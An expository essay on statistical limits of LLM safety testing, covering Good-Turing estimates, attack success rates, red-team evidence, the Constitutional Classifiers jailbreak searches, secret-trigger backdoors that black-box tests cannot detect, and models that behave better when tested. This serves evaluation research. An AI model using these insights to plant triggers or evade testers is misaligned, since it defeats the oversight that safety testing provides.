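Suppose the pharmacy draws 10,000 prompts at random from its log and finds 90 bad answers. A pharmacist sorts them into 20 types, such as confusing two medicines with similar names, and the developer fixes every type. The observed failure rate of 0.9% is now out of date. If the fixes work and cause no new problems, the remaining failures are all of types the test did not find.

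"Coverage" has three meanings when testers cite it, as they often do, as evidence that few kinds of failure remain unseen. Topic coverage is the share of listed subjects or harms that the test includes. For example, *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports how many of six threat categories its attacks triggered. One prompt is enough to cover a category, so a test can have full topic coverage while the model has almost any failure rate on the other prompts in each category.

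Coverage can also mean the share of some space that the test reaches, such as the possible patterns of activity inside the model. The third meaning, sample coverage, comes from ecology and is the probability that the next draw belongs to a kind already seen. The missing mass is the probability that it belongs to an unseen kind. Only sample coverage supports a numerical claim about new prompts, because it weights each kind by how often it occurs. The test prompts must still be random draws from the distribution the claim is about.

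### Which risks the benchmarks include

Yu and colleagues sorted the 210 safety benchmarks in their review by how well people understand the risks, rather than by topic.

| Kind of risk | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified and monitored | 170 | Bias templates, fixed jailbreaks |
| Expected but not well understood | 33 | Searches for new jailbreaks |
| Documented elsewhere, rarely treated as a safety risk | 5 | Data that differ from the training data |
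| Unforeseen | 2 | Herding among several models |

The benchmarks give little attention to misuse of tools, failures in multi-step reasoning and harms to vulnerable groups. In 68% of them, the model answers isolated prompts with no follow-up, and only 34% specify which risks they leave out. AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, compared three earlier benchmarks with its own detailed list of risks. The most comprehensive of the three covered 71% of the list. Discrimination against protected groups was among the main omissions.

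These counts show where evidence is thin, but not how often models fail there. They also give a benchmark with 100 prompts the same weight as one with 10,000.

### Coverage inside the model

In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure how thoroughly a set of prompts exercises a model's internal representation of harmful concepts. They run 100 harmful prompts through the model and record its activations in four middle layers. They then use principal component analysis to find the 64 directions in which these activations vary most. In Vicuna-7B, one direction responded most strongly to prompts about homemade weapons and another to prompts about self-harm.

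Six scores measure how much of this space a test set reaches. Three concern single directions: how many directions the prompts activate strongly, how many are among the two strongest for at least one prompt, and how many levels of intensity occur. The other three concern combinations: which pairs of directions are active together, which clusters of similar prompts the test set reaches, and whether it reaches their edges.

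Wei and colleagues added different kinds of prompts to a basic set of harmful requests and compared RACC with older measures based on individual neurons. The table gives the average change in score for three models with about 7 billion parameters on two benchmarks.

| Added prompts | RACC, SorryBench | Neurons, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neurons, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
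| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |
| Rewordings | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |

RACC is clearly better at ignoring harmless prompts. When half the prompts in a pool were harmless or reworded, the half that RACC ranked highest contained 70% of the useful prompts on SorryBench, compared with 25% for the neuron measures. In a pool of attempted jailbreaks, the top half contained about 110 successful ones, compared with 89.

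The larger increase from successful jailbreaks is less reliable. In a further check on Vicuna-7B with the default settings, adding ordinary harmful requests raised five of the six scores on both benchmarks more than adding successful jailbreaks did, although the paper's text describes the opposite.

A higher score therefore predicted a more varied set of harmful prompts and, less consistently, more successful attacks. Wei and colleagues did not test whether a model that passes a high-scoring set fails less often on new prompts, which a tester would need to know.

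The score also depends on the 100 initial prompts. When these came from two categories of harm and the test prompts came from two others, the score was 25% lower than when the categories matched. Wei and colleagues take this as evidence that RACC measures the intended concepts. But it is a drawback for someone looking for unknown harms, because prompts about a harm missing from the initial prompts will tend to score low.

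### The Good-Turing estimate

The missing mass can be estimated even though it concerns things that nobody has seen. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts how I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a way to do this while working on German naval Enigma ciphers in the Second World War.

Suppose 12 of the pharmacy's 20 failure types occurred exactly once. The tester shuffles the 10,000 results and looks at the last one. It shows a failure type missing from the other 9,999 only if that type occurs once in the whole set. There are 12 such results, and each result is equally likely to come last, so the probability is 12 in 10,000, or 0.12%. This is the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next prompt reveals a new type of failure.

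In symbols, let type $i$ occur with probability $p_i$ on each prompt, and let $f_1$ be the number of types seen exactly once in $n$ prompts. A type occurs exactly once with probability $np_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$. Adding these up and dividing by $n$ gives

$$\frac{\operatorname{E}[f_1]}{n} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

The right side is the expected missing mass after $n-1$ prompts, because type $i$ contributes $p_i$ whenever all $n-1$ prompts miss it. One more prompt can only reduce the missing mass, so the estimate is on average slightly too high. Prompts that get good answers count towards $n$ but not towards $f_1$. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) gives a guarantee for this version, which counts only the types the tester cares about.

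The estimate needs a confidence margin. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses one that holds for any distribution and is based on $\sqrt{\ln(4/\gamma)/n}$, where $\gamma$ is the permitted probability of error. For 95% confidence and 10,000 prompts, this term alone is 2.1 percentage points, about 17 times the estimate. For rare failures, the standard error is much smaller, roughly $\sqrt{f_1+2f_2}/n$, where $f_2$ is the number of types seen twice. If $f_2$ is four, the approximate 95% upper bound is 0.19%. This bound relies on a normal approximation and falls to zero when no type occurs exactly once or twice.

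Splitting the sample avoids the approximation. The tester lists the failure types in the first 5,000 prompts, then counts how many of the other 5,000 show a type that isn't on the list. If there are eight, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the missing mass is 0.29%. If there are none, the rule of three applies. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) uses the rule this way to decide when to stop collecting conversations with AI agents. After 150 conversations with no new kind of decision, fewer than 2% of future conversations should contain one, with 95% confidence.

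### Why the number of unseen types is harder to estimate

A missing mass of 0.12% could consist of 12 failure types that each occur once in 10,000 prompts, or of 1.2 million types that each occur once in a billion. The number of types seen twice helps distinguish these cases, but it can't provide an upper limit on the number of unseen types. There could always be another million types with a combined probability of one in a million, and a test of 10,000 prompts would miss all of them 99% of the time.

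*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) illustrates the difference with an example. A language model answered the same question 15 times, and the answers had six different meanings, three of which occurred only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is therefore 3/15, or 20%. The example assumes that there are 21 unseen meanings with a probability of 1% each, so the true missing mass is 21% and the estimate is only one percentage point too low.

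*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes a way to estimate the total number of meanings by dividing the number seen by the estimated sample coverage. Here that gives 6/0.8, or 7.5 meanings, when the assumed number is 27. The formula treats the share of probability seen as the share of meanings seen, but these match only if all meanings are equally common.

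More sophisticated methods can also produce impossible estimates. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, repeatedly asked language models to name theorems and diseases, then extrapolated to 100 times as many answers. They estimated that Mistral-7B knows 1,723 diseases of specific parts of the body but only 1,276 diseases of all kinds. In three of their 18 comparisons, the estimate for a narrow category is larger than the estimate for the broad category that contains it.

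### From software testing to users

Software testers use the Good-Turing estimate in fuzzing, which looks for bugs by automatically sending a program huge numbers of inputs. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) treats each input like an animal caught in a forest, and each path through the program like a species. If no bug has appeared, the first one would be a new species, so the chance of a new species is an upper bound on the chance of a bug. In tests on six programs, totalling 8.2 months of fuzzing, the estimates became more accurate as the number of inputs grew.

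When a chatbot test finds no failures, this adds little to the rule of three. Böhme's estimate is below $3/n$ only if fewer than three kinds of ordinary response occurred exactly once. The method is more useful once a test has found some failures.

One input can also reveal several new things at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which a program has run 100 times and 1,021 sections of its code have run exactly once. Dividing 1,021 by 100 gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. They instead count the runs that reached at least one such section, which is 3 of the 100, or 3%. On eight real programs, this reduced the median error to a fifth. In the same way, if one of the chatbot's answers both confuses two medicines and invents a source, the tester should count the answer once.

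*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, July 2026) applies the method to defect reports from users instead of results from fuzzers. The bound is the number of defects that users reported exactly once, divided by the total number of reports. It assumes that the reports are independent draws from the user population and reflect how many users met each defect. It would not work on a list with one entry per bug, or if users had stopped complaining. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) calls a similar problem "silence-induced false stability".

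Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas prove that the estimate is, on average, at least as high as the true value, which is a much weaker guarantee than a 95% bound. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects, the estimate after 25 reports averaged 29.3%, compared with a true average of 27.7%, but it was at or above the true value in only 53% of samples. They tested the method only on simulated data.

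The estimate also depends on the denominator. Every draw in the simulation is an encounter with a defect, but only 90 of the pharmacy's 10,000 answers were bad. Dividing the pharmacy's 12 types by its 90 bad answers gives 13%, which estimates the share of bad answers that will be of a new type. To estimate the share of all answers that will be bad in a new way, the tester has to divide the 12 by 10,000.

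The paper also argues that defects hidden behind other defects need no special treatment, since only users who get past the first defect can reach the second. This is true while the first defect remains. Suppose the chatbot crashes on every question about liquid medicine and would otherwise recommend an overdose. Many users report the crash, so it doesn't add to the number of defects reported only once. When the developer fixes the crash, all of those users become exposed to the overdose advice.

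No published work seems to apply Good-Turing directly to the types of failure found in red-teaming language models. The closest uses include *Bellman Language Models*, which applies it to kinds of decision, and *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which uses it to study facts that appear only once in the training data.

### Sorting, searching and severity

The result depends heavily on how the tester sorts the failures. If the pharmacist treats each of the 90 bad answers as its own type, the estimated missing mass is 0.9%, the same as the original failure rate. If "bad answer" is the only type, the estimate is zero. A sensible rule is to put two failures in the same type if one fix would remove both, but it is hard to know in advance whether it would.

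Testing the repaired chatbot on new prompts avoids the sorting problem. About 2,500 clean answers would show, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below 0.12%. The test would also catch fixes that didn't work. Good-Turing is more useful before the repairs, for judging whether further testing is likely to find new types of failure.

Guided searches violate the sampling assumption. The missing mass will look small if a program keeps trying variations on a successful attack, because it sees the same types many times, and large if the program avoids anything it has already found, because it sees most types only once. *CART* (2026), a red-teaming system that uses each result to help choose the next test, found more failures than fixed prompts did. The paper rightly adds that its results "do not estimate failure rates in real deployment". Böhme found that the estimates worked fairly well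 even for a fuzzer that adapts its inputs, but they predicted what the fuzzer would find next, not what users would encounter.

Even a correct estimate counts a spelling mistake and a fatal overdose equally. At a million prompts a month, a missing mass of 0.12% means about 1,200 failures of unseen types, any of which could be worse than everything on the pharmacist's list. The tester can apply the method to dangerous answers alone, but if the 10,000 prompts produced none, the estimate is zero. The tester then has only the rule of three, which gives a 95% upper bound of 3 in 10,000, or up to 300 dangerous answers a month.

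## Red-team searches and claims that a model never fails

Suppose the pharmacy hires a red-teamer, who sends the chatbot 200 prompts and gets 30 dangerous answers. This 15% rate doesn't estimate how often customers get dangerous answers, because the red-teamer wrote every prompt to cause one and dropped approaches that weren't working. A more skilled red-teamer might have got 60 dangerous answers from the same chatbot, and one who kept resending the first prompt that worked might have got 190. Any one of these answers proves that the chatbot can fail, but the share of attempts that succeed depends on both the search and the chatbot.

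### What an attack success rate measures

Red-team studies usually report an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name is misleading, because the figure is normally the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. A goal is a harmful request, such as one for help with a phishing website. Some studies make only one attempt at each goal, while others make several hundred and count the goal as achieved if any attempt succeeds.

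Their main example is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B. An attack that varies the sampling settings had a success rate of 89%, while GCG, which searches for strings of tokens, had a success rate of 31%. But the first attack got 392 responses to each request, from which a scoring model picked the most promising one, while GCG got a single response. If a request has an elicitation probability of 1%, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 responses is a failure. We therefore can't tell from the two rates which attack is better.

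Repeated attempts can elicit harmful responses to many requests without any jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from another study and sent each one unaltered to Llama 2 7B 50 times at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as harmful. The original study had reported 31% with one response per request, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 attempts. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a sophisticated jailbreak clearly needs to beat simple repetition before it gets credit for a high score.

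Repeating a request helps only if it succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. In an experiment with 100 other requests, the success rate for a single response stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the rate for the best of 49 responses rose with temperature. Higher temperatures gave more requests a small chance of success on each attempt, so more of them succeeded at least once in 49 attempts.

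Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that two attack success rates can be compared if they estimate comparable quantities and do so accurately. The quantities are comparable only if both rates are based on the same kinds of goal, the same definition of success and the same number of attempts. Accuracy depends on the requests and the judge. For example, one study had ten requests in its category of forbidden political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would clearly be allowed.

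A judge can also make two equally safe systems look different. In an example from the paper, both systems fail half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, yet the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. The judge catches 90% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its good responses, but it catches 76% of the second system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its good responses. Using the same judge for both systems therefore doesn't ensure a fair comparison. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) adds that there is no consensus on how to judge success.

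Even a fair comparison only ranks systems under one kind of attack. To get a failure rate in use, the tester would also need to know how many users attack the system, what they want, and how skilled and persistent they are.

### When a failed search is evidence

Suppose the pharmacy's red-teamer finds nothing. Kaur extends the likelihood ratio for clean benchmarks to this case. Let $q_1$ be the probability that the search succeeds against an unsafe model, and $q_0$ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If $n$ independent searches all fail, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to acceptable is

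$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

Kaur measures the evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe. The table compares two hypothetical procedures. The last column, which is not in Kaur's paper, gives the probability that an acceptable model passes all the searches.

| Success against unsafe model | Success against acceptable model | Failed searches | Evidence | Chance that an acceptable model survives |
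|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 3.17 bits | 90% |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 2.92 bits | 0.008% |

One failed search with the first procedure lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to 10%. About 4,400 clean benchmark prompts would provide as much evidence if the risky failure rate were 0.1% and the acceptable rate 0.05%. Five failed searches with the second procedure provide slightly less evidence than one with the first.

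In the last column, the second procedure looks much worse. Five failed searches would be fairly good evidence that the model is safe, but they almost never happen, because the procedure breaks nearly every model. The tester will usually see successes, and each one raises the odds that the model is unsafe by only 6%, whereas a success with the first procedure multiplies those odds by nine. Both procedures succeed against 90% of unsafe models, so that rate alone can't show how useful a red team is.

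These calculations count each campaign as one trial, where a campaign is a complete attempt in which later prompts depend on earlier responses. Kaur stresses that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last response, has run one trial, not a hundred. Running another trial means starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared information.

Separate red-team campaigns can all miss the same fault. Suppose a team finds the fault in nine out of ten unsafe models, and the tenth has a kind of fault that nobody on the team knows how to look for. Five campaigns by this team will still miss one unsafe model in ten. If each campaign's misses were independent of the others', all five would miss only one in 100,000. Hiring people with different backgrounds may help more than repeating the same campaign.

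### Positive controls

To estimate $q_1$, the tester can run campaigns against a positive control, a model known to have the fault, and count how many find it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the detection rate, and that nobody can judge how much evidence a failed search provides without that rate.

Measuring the rate precisely would be expensive. Suppose the pharmacy pays for 20 campaigns before testing its own chatbot. Ten campaigns against a positive control succeed nine times, and ten against an acceptable model succeed once. The best estimates of $q_1$ and $q_0$ are 90% and 10%, but the 95% lower bound on $q_1$ is 61% and the upper bound on $q_0$ is 39%. At those bounds, a failed campaign provides only 0.6 bits instead of 3.17.

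The control may also be a poor substitute for the model under test. If a developer creates the unsafe control by removing a model's safety training, almost any red-teamer will make it fail, which gives a high $q_1$. The model under test might have a much subtler fault, or it might detect that it is being tested and behave better than the control did. In either case, the measured $q_1$ is too high.

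Estimating $q_0$ is even harder, because it requires a model that is known to be acceptable. If testers had a reliable way to identify such a model, they could apply that method to the model under test. Where no estimate is possible, Kaur suggests using an upper limit on $q_0$, which gives a cautious figure for the evidence. Testers also have to decide what "acceptable" means for a model that a red team can sometimes break. One option is to call a model acceptable if breaking it takes more time or skill than likely attackers have.

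### Two searches of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports two large searches for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to a whole list of forbidden questions. Both searches targeted a version of Claude guarded by classifiers, which screen prompts and responses for dangerous content. Participants testing the prototype found none, but someone found one during a public demonstration of a later version.

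| | Prototype | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| People | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Duration | Two months | Seven days |
| Forbidden questions | Ten | Eight |
| People who got answers to every question | 0 | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1, and 1 borderline |

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the same work, reports the hours for the prototype, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. Participants submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

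The demonstration tested a different system, so it doesn't refute the first result. The prototype in the first trial refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical. Anthropic's updated version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. The first trial's questions covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the demonstration's covered only chemical weapons. Participants in the demonstration could also check their answers with an automated grader, whereas those in the first trial mostly got one round of feedback and one retry.

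The first result showed only that none of these people, in roughly that many hours, got the prototype to answer all ten questions in enough detail. If the 183 people worked independently and were a random sample of similar people, the upper confidence bound on the chance that another such person would succeed is 1.6%.

One success among 339 people is 0.3%, well within that bound. If the chance had also been one in 339 for the prototype, 183 people would have found nothing 58% of the time, so the two results are consistent with the systems being identical. A small chance per person is also less reassuring than it sounds, because one successful person can share the method with everyone else. If each person has a one in 339 chance, a thousand people have a 95% chance of at least one success.

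Sharma and colleagues went further and wrote that their approach "effectively defends against universal jailbreaks". They also excluded one report that initially seemed successful, because a fault in the surrounding software had caused the result. Excluding it was reasonable in a test of the classifiers, but the result would count as evidence against the same claim about the whole product.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a paid red-team search of a newer system that found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries. Experts outside that programme then found universal jailbreaks in the same system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

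Red-teaming of the final version, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts. A similar search of an earlier version found four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries, so that version can serve as a rough positive control. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would find none about a third of the time. Finding none in the final version is therefore only weak evidence that it is harder to break than the earlier one.

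### One secret trigger

However well a search discriminates, it can't establish that a model never fails. Suppose a model behaves perfectly unless the prompt contains one secret, randomly chosen string of ten tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $(10^5)^{10} = 10^{50}$ possible ten-token strings.

A prompt of 2,000 tokens contains 1,991 strings of ten consecutive tokens. Testing ten billion prompts of that length every day for a century would cover fewer than $2 \times 10^{18}$ strings. The chance that the trigger is among them is less than $2 \times 10^{-32}$. Choosing each prompt based on earlier responses doesn't help, because until a prompt contains the trigger, every response is what a model without a trigger would give. This applies to any black-box test, where the tester sees only prompts and responses.

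A trigger this rare has almost no effect on the failure rate, because no customer would type the string by accident. A certificate that the model fails on at most 1% of customers' prompts would still be correct, but the claim that it never fails would be false. Anyone who knew the string could make the model fail every time.

Torabi Dashti and Basin (2020), in *A Theory of Black-Box Tests*, prove a more general limit, which doesn't depend on how many inputs there are. They call a requirement an obligation if the system must be able to do something, and a prohibition if the system must not do something. A test can verify that the pharmacy's chatbot is able to answer in Polish, because one Polish answer is enough. But it can't verify that the chatbot never recommends an overdose, even in response to one particular prompt, unless the tester has extra information. If the tester knows, for instance,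 that the chatbot always gives the same response to the same prompt, one response is enough to show whether it ever recommends an overdose for that prompt.

### Certifying several distributions at once

In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) ask when a finite test can support claims that go beyond one distribution. Their positive result is about estimating a model's average failure rate in each of $m$ environments, such as the 20 branches of a pharmacy chain.

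If the branches' customers ask entirely different questions, the tester has to sample each branch separately, and estimating all the rates to within $\varepsilon$ takes at least on the order of $m/\varepsilon^2$ samples. If the questions overlap, the tester can use one sample for all branches. The tester draws prompts from a distribution $q$ that covers every branch reasonably well, then weights the results by each branch's density ratio.

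The number of samples depends on how well a single distribution can cover all the branches. Wu and colleagues measure this with the $\chi^2$-radius $V$. If $p_i$ is the distribution of prompts at branch $i$,

$$V = \min_q \max_i \sum_x q(x)\left(\frac{p_i(x)}{q(x)} - 1\right)^2$$

Up to a constant factor, the sample size needed for all the estimates to be accurate together with probability $1-\delta$ is at most

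$$\frac{(1+V)\,\ln(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

If no question is more than twice as common at any branch as in the shared sample, $V$ is at most 1, and the sample size grows only with the logarithm of the number of branches. If 20 branches have no questions in common, $V$ is 19, and sharing the sample does not reduce the number of questions needed. Wu and colleagues also prove that the dependence on $V$ is unavoidable for a broad class of methods, provided that no density ratio is extremely large.

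The result extends to infinitely many environments when each is within a small total variation distance of some distribution in a finite set.

The theory assumes that the tester knows every distribution exactly, which nobody does for real prompts. It also concerns the failure rate at each branch, which is an average, so estimating the rate at the worst branch doesn't reveal the worst prompt.

### Why worst cases resist black-box tests

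The negative result concerns Boolean circuits, networks of simple logic gates that take $n$ bits and return one. Suppose an output of 1 means failure, and a tester wants to estimate how many of the $2^n$ possible inputs fail. Wu and colleagues prove that no black-box method can do this reliably for every circuit of limited size unless it makes an enormous number of queries. The proof goes as follows:

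1. Take one circuit that never fails and another that fails on a block of $W$ consecutive inputs, with the position of the block chosen at random.
2. Let the tester make $T$ queries. As long as every input passes, the tester has no information about which circuit it is, so adapting the queries doesn't help.
3. The chance that any query lands in the block is at most $TW/2^n$. If $TW$ is at most a quarter of $2^n$, the tester misses the block at least three times in four.
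4. After an unbroken run of passes, the tester must give the same estimate for both circuits. The true numbers are 0 and $W$, so the estimate is wrong by at least $W/2$ for one of them.

The second circuit can be small because it only has to check whether the input lies between two fixed numbers. For 100-bit inputs and $10^{15}$ queries, the failing block could contain 300 trillion inputs and the tester would still usually miss it. But that is only about one in $4 \times 10^{15}$ of all inputs, so a random sample could support a very low upper bound on the failure rate.

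A small circuit can be hard to test even if a few thousand bits are enough to describe it, because nearly every query returns a pass, and a pass rules out very few of the possible circuits. The theorem holds even when the number of queries is much larger than the number of bits in the circuit's description.

### Real models are not arbitrary functions

One could object that nobody hides a random block of failures in a language model. Training adjusts the same parameters for all kinds of text, so a model that gives a dangerous answer to one question often gives dangerous answers to similar questions. If so, a test that covers many kinds of question would find most faults without trying every prompt.

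Wu and colleagues accept that structure can make a difference, and give the example of parity functions, which output whether the number of 1s in certain positions of the input is odd or even. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If a tester knows that a program computes some parity function, but not which one, a wrong program would pass 20 random tests only about one time in a million. Passing them is therefore strong evidence that the program is right on every input.

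No one has established a comparable property for language models. Wu and colleagues expect their impossibility result to extend to neural networks, including the transformers behind language models, but they don't prove it. The reply gives good reason to think that passing a varied test is evidence about behaviour on similar prompts, but little reason to believe a universal claim, because a few failures could be isolated even if most are spread out. It is weakest against deliberate tampering, since someone who plants a trigger is trying to create the kind of fault that ordinary training would not.

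A more modest claim is that small changes to a prompt don't cause a failure. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) examines when an outside tester can estimate how often a model fails under such changes, as random sampling can estimate its ordinary error rate. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 100-token prompt has about ten million versions with one token replaced and about 50 trillion with two. If the model always gives the same response to the same prompt, a tester could check every one-token change for a few prompts, but not every two-token change.

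### What a proof about one component covers

Access to a model's internals can replace some of this testing with proof. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, do this for guardrail classifiers, models that detect harmful prompts. A transformer turns each prompt into a list of numbers $x$, and the final layer calculates a score:

$$f(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

Training fixes $w$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the order of scores. The classifier blocks the prompt if the score is above a threshold.

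Kezins and colleagues ran 10,000 toxic examples through each classifier and drew a box around the resulting points. Every point in the box satisfies $l_i \le x_i \le u_i$ for each number $x_i$, so the lowest value of $w \cdot x + b$ is

$$z_{\min} = \sum_i \min(w_i l_i, w_i u_i) + b$$

If $\sigma(z_{\min})$ is above the threshold, the classifier blocks every point in the box. This claim covers infinitely many points, and one short calculation is enough to check it.

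All three classifiers failed, both with a single box and with several smaller ones. This proves that each box contains a point that the classifier would let through, but not that any prompt produces that point. Some of the toxic examples themselves scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds, which is more direct evidence of failure. A box drawn around all the examples must fail if even one of them does, so running the classifiers on the examples would have revealed the problem.

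The team also fitted bell curves to the points and calculated how much of each fitted distribution the classifier would block. The results were 90% for the classifier based on GPT-2, 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for BERT. The accuracy of these figures depends on how well the curves fit the data. On 100 toxic examples, the GPT-2 classifier caught 85, fewer than the calculation implied, while the Llama classifier caught all 100. A lower threshold raised BERT's figure to 100%, but the BERT classifier then also blocked 59 of 100 harmless examples.

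Even a successful proof would cover only the final layer. A jailbreak could change the wording so that the transformer produces a point outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and add that the method guarantees nothing about kinds of harm missing from the examples. A proof about the classifier also wouldn't show how the model behind it responds to prompts that get through.

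Proofs are more useful when the component is simple and every response must pass through it. The pharmacy could let its chatbot state doses only by filling in a form, which an ordinary program checks against a table of maximum doses before showing the answer. A proof that the program never passes a number above the table's limit would hold for every prompt, including one with a secret trigger. It would not cover a wrong entry in the table, a customer who takes the dose twice, or advice to take "a bit more" in the text around the form.

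## Toxicity: prompt corpora and imperfect graders

Nobody can list everything that counts as toxic, so an ordinary program cannot check text for toxicity the way it can check a dose against a table. Toxicity tests therefore depend on classifiers and language models as graders, whose mistakes affect the score.

### Half-sentences from the web

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) introduced the best-known set of prompts for measuring toxicity, *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took sentences from English web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and scored them for toxicity from 0 to 1 with Perspective, an automated service. Perspective defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. They sampled 25,000 sentences from each quarter of that range and cut each one in half. The first half, about 12 tokens long on average, is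 the prompt. A model continues it for up to 20 tokens, and the continuation counts as toxic if Perspective scores it at 0.5 or higher.

Unlike most prompt sets, this one is a sample from a population that a tester can describe, so the results support claims about other sentence openings from the same kind of web text. The set draws equally from four toxicity bands, but toxic sentences are much rarer online, so a tester who wants a rate for web text as a whole has to weight each band by its real share.

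Most chatbot use now falls outside that population, so no weighting of the results can represent it. A user may ask a question, write in Polish or be forty messages into an argument.

Scores from the same corpus can also come from very different prompts. *DecodingTrust* (2023), an assessment of GPT models, reports a toxicity probability of around 1% on non-toxic prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues instead drew from 1,196 especially challenging toxic prompts and added adversarial instructions before them. For three of their five models, they found with 95% confidence that at least 83% of the resulting prompts had an elicitation probability above 10%. The models and graders differed too, but a reader who sees only the corpus name can't tell which kind of test produced a score.

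### One response or the worst of 25

The "toxicity probability" in these reports is not the chance that a response is toxic. Gehman and colleagues sampled 25 continuations of each prompt and counted the prompts with at least one toxic continuation. If a prompt has an elicitation probability of 1%, the chance of at least one toxic response in 25 is

$$1 - 0.99^{25} = 22\%$$

Other testers report different quantities. For its first LLaMA models, Meta graded one greedy response per prompt, generated by always picking the most likely next token. HELM, a public benchmark that compares many models, samples five responses per prompt. Its main toxicity measure is the share of all responses that are toxic, according to *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023). If a model has an elicitation probability of 1% on every prompt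 but its greedy responses are always harmless, a grader that makes no errors would find no toxicity with Meta's method and an average of 1% with HELM's.

| What the tester reports | Result |
|---|---|
| Toxic responses, one greedy response per prompt | 0% |
| Toxic responses, as a share of all sampled responses | 1% |
| Prompts with a toxic response among 5 | 4.9% |
| Prompts with a toxic response among 25 | 22% |

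A worst-of-25 score gives only a range for the average probability that a single continuation is toxic. In the 2020 study, GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 samples for 50% of the non-toxic prompts. The average probability could therefore be anywhere from 2.7%, if every prompt is equally risky, to 50%, if half the prompts always produce toxic text and the rest never do. For the 1% score in *DecodingTrust*, the range is 0.04% to 1%.

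Gehman and colleagues also report the expected maximum toxicity, the highest of each prompt's 25 scores, averaged over prompts. It depends on how many responses the tester samples. With no prompt at all, each of their five models reached an expected maximum above 0.5 within 100 samples, and most needed only 1,000 samples to exceed 0.9.

### When most flags are wrong

Suppose 0.1% of a chatbot's responses are toxic, and a grader flags 90% of toxic responses (its sensitivity) and passes 99% of harmless ones (its specificity). Among 100,000 responses, it flags 90 of the 100 toxic ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. It therefore flags 1.09% of all responses, and only 8% of the responses it flags are toxic.

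If the developer makes this chatbot ten times safer, the share of flagged responses falls only from 1.09% to 1.01%. Repeated sampling makes false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose a model never writes anything toxic, but the grader has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each response. This model also scores 22% on the worst-of-25 measure.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers attacked four open models with five methods, and people labelled 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 (22%) were harmful. The text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses, but its statement that labels became rarer as harm increased fits the counts. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, which gives the judge more chances to flag a harmless response by mistake.

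The team then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and reported that they did only slightly better than chance on average. These were difficult cases because the first judge had already flagged every response in the subset, which removed most of the obvious refusals. Accuracy on all responses should therefore be higher. Labelling only flagged responses also can't show how many harmful ones the first judge missed.

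### Correcting the count

If the tester knows the grader's error rates, simple algebra recovers the true failure rate $F$. The flagged share $r$ consists of correct flags and false alarms:

$$r = F \cdot \text{sens} + (1-F)(1-\text{spec})$$

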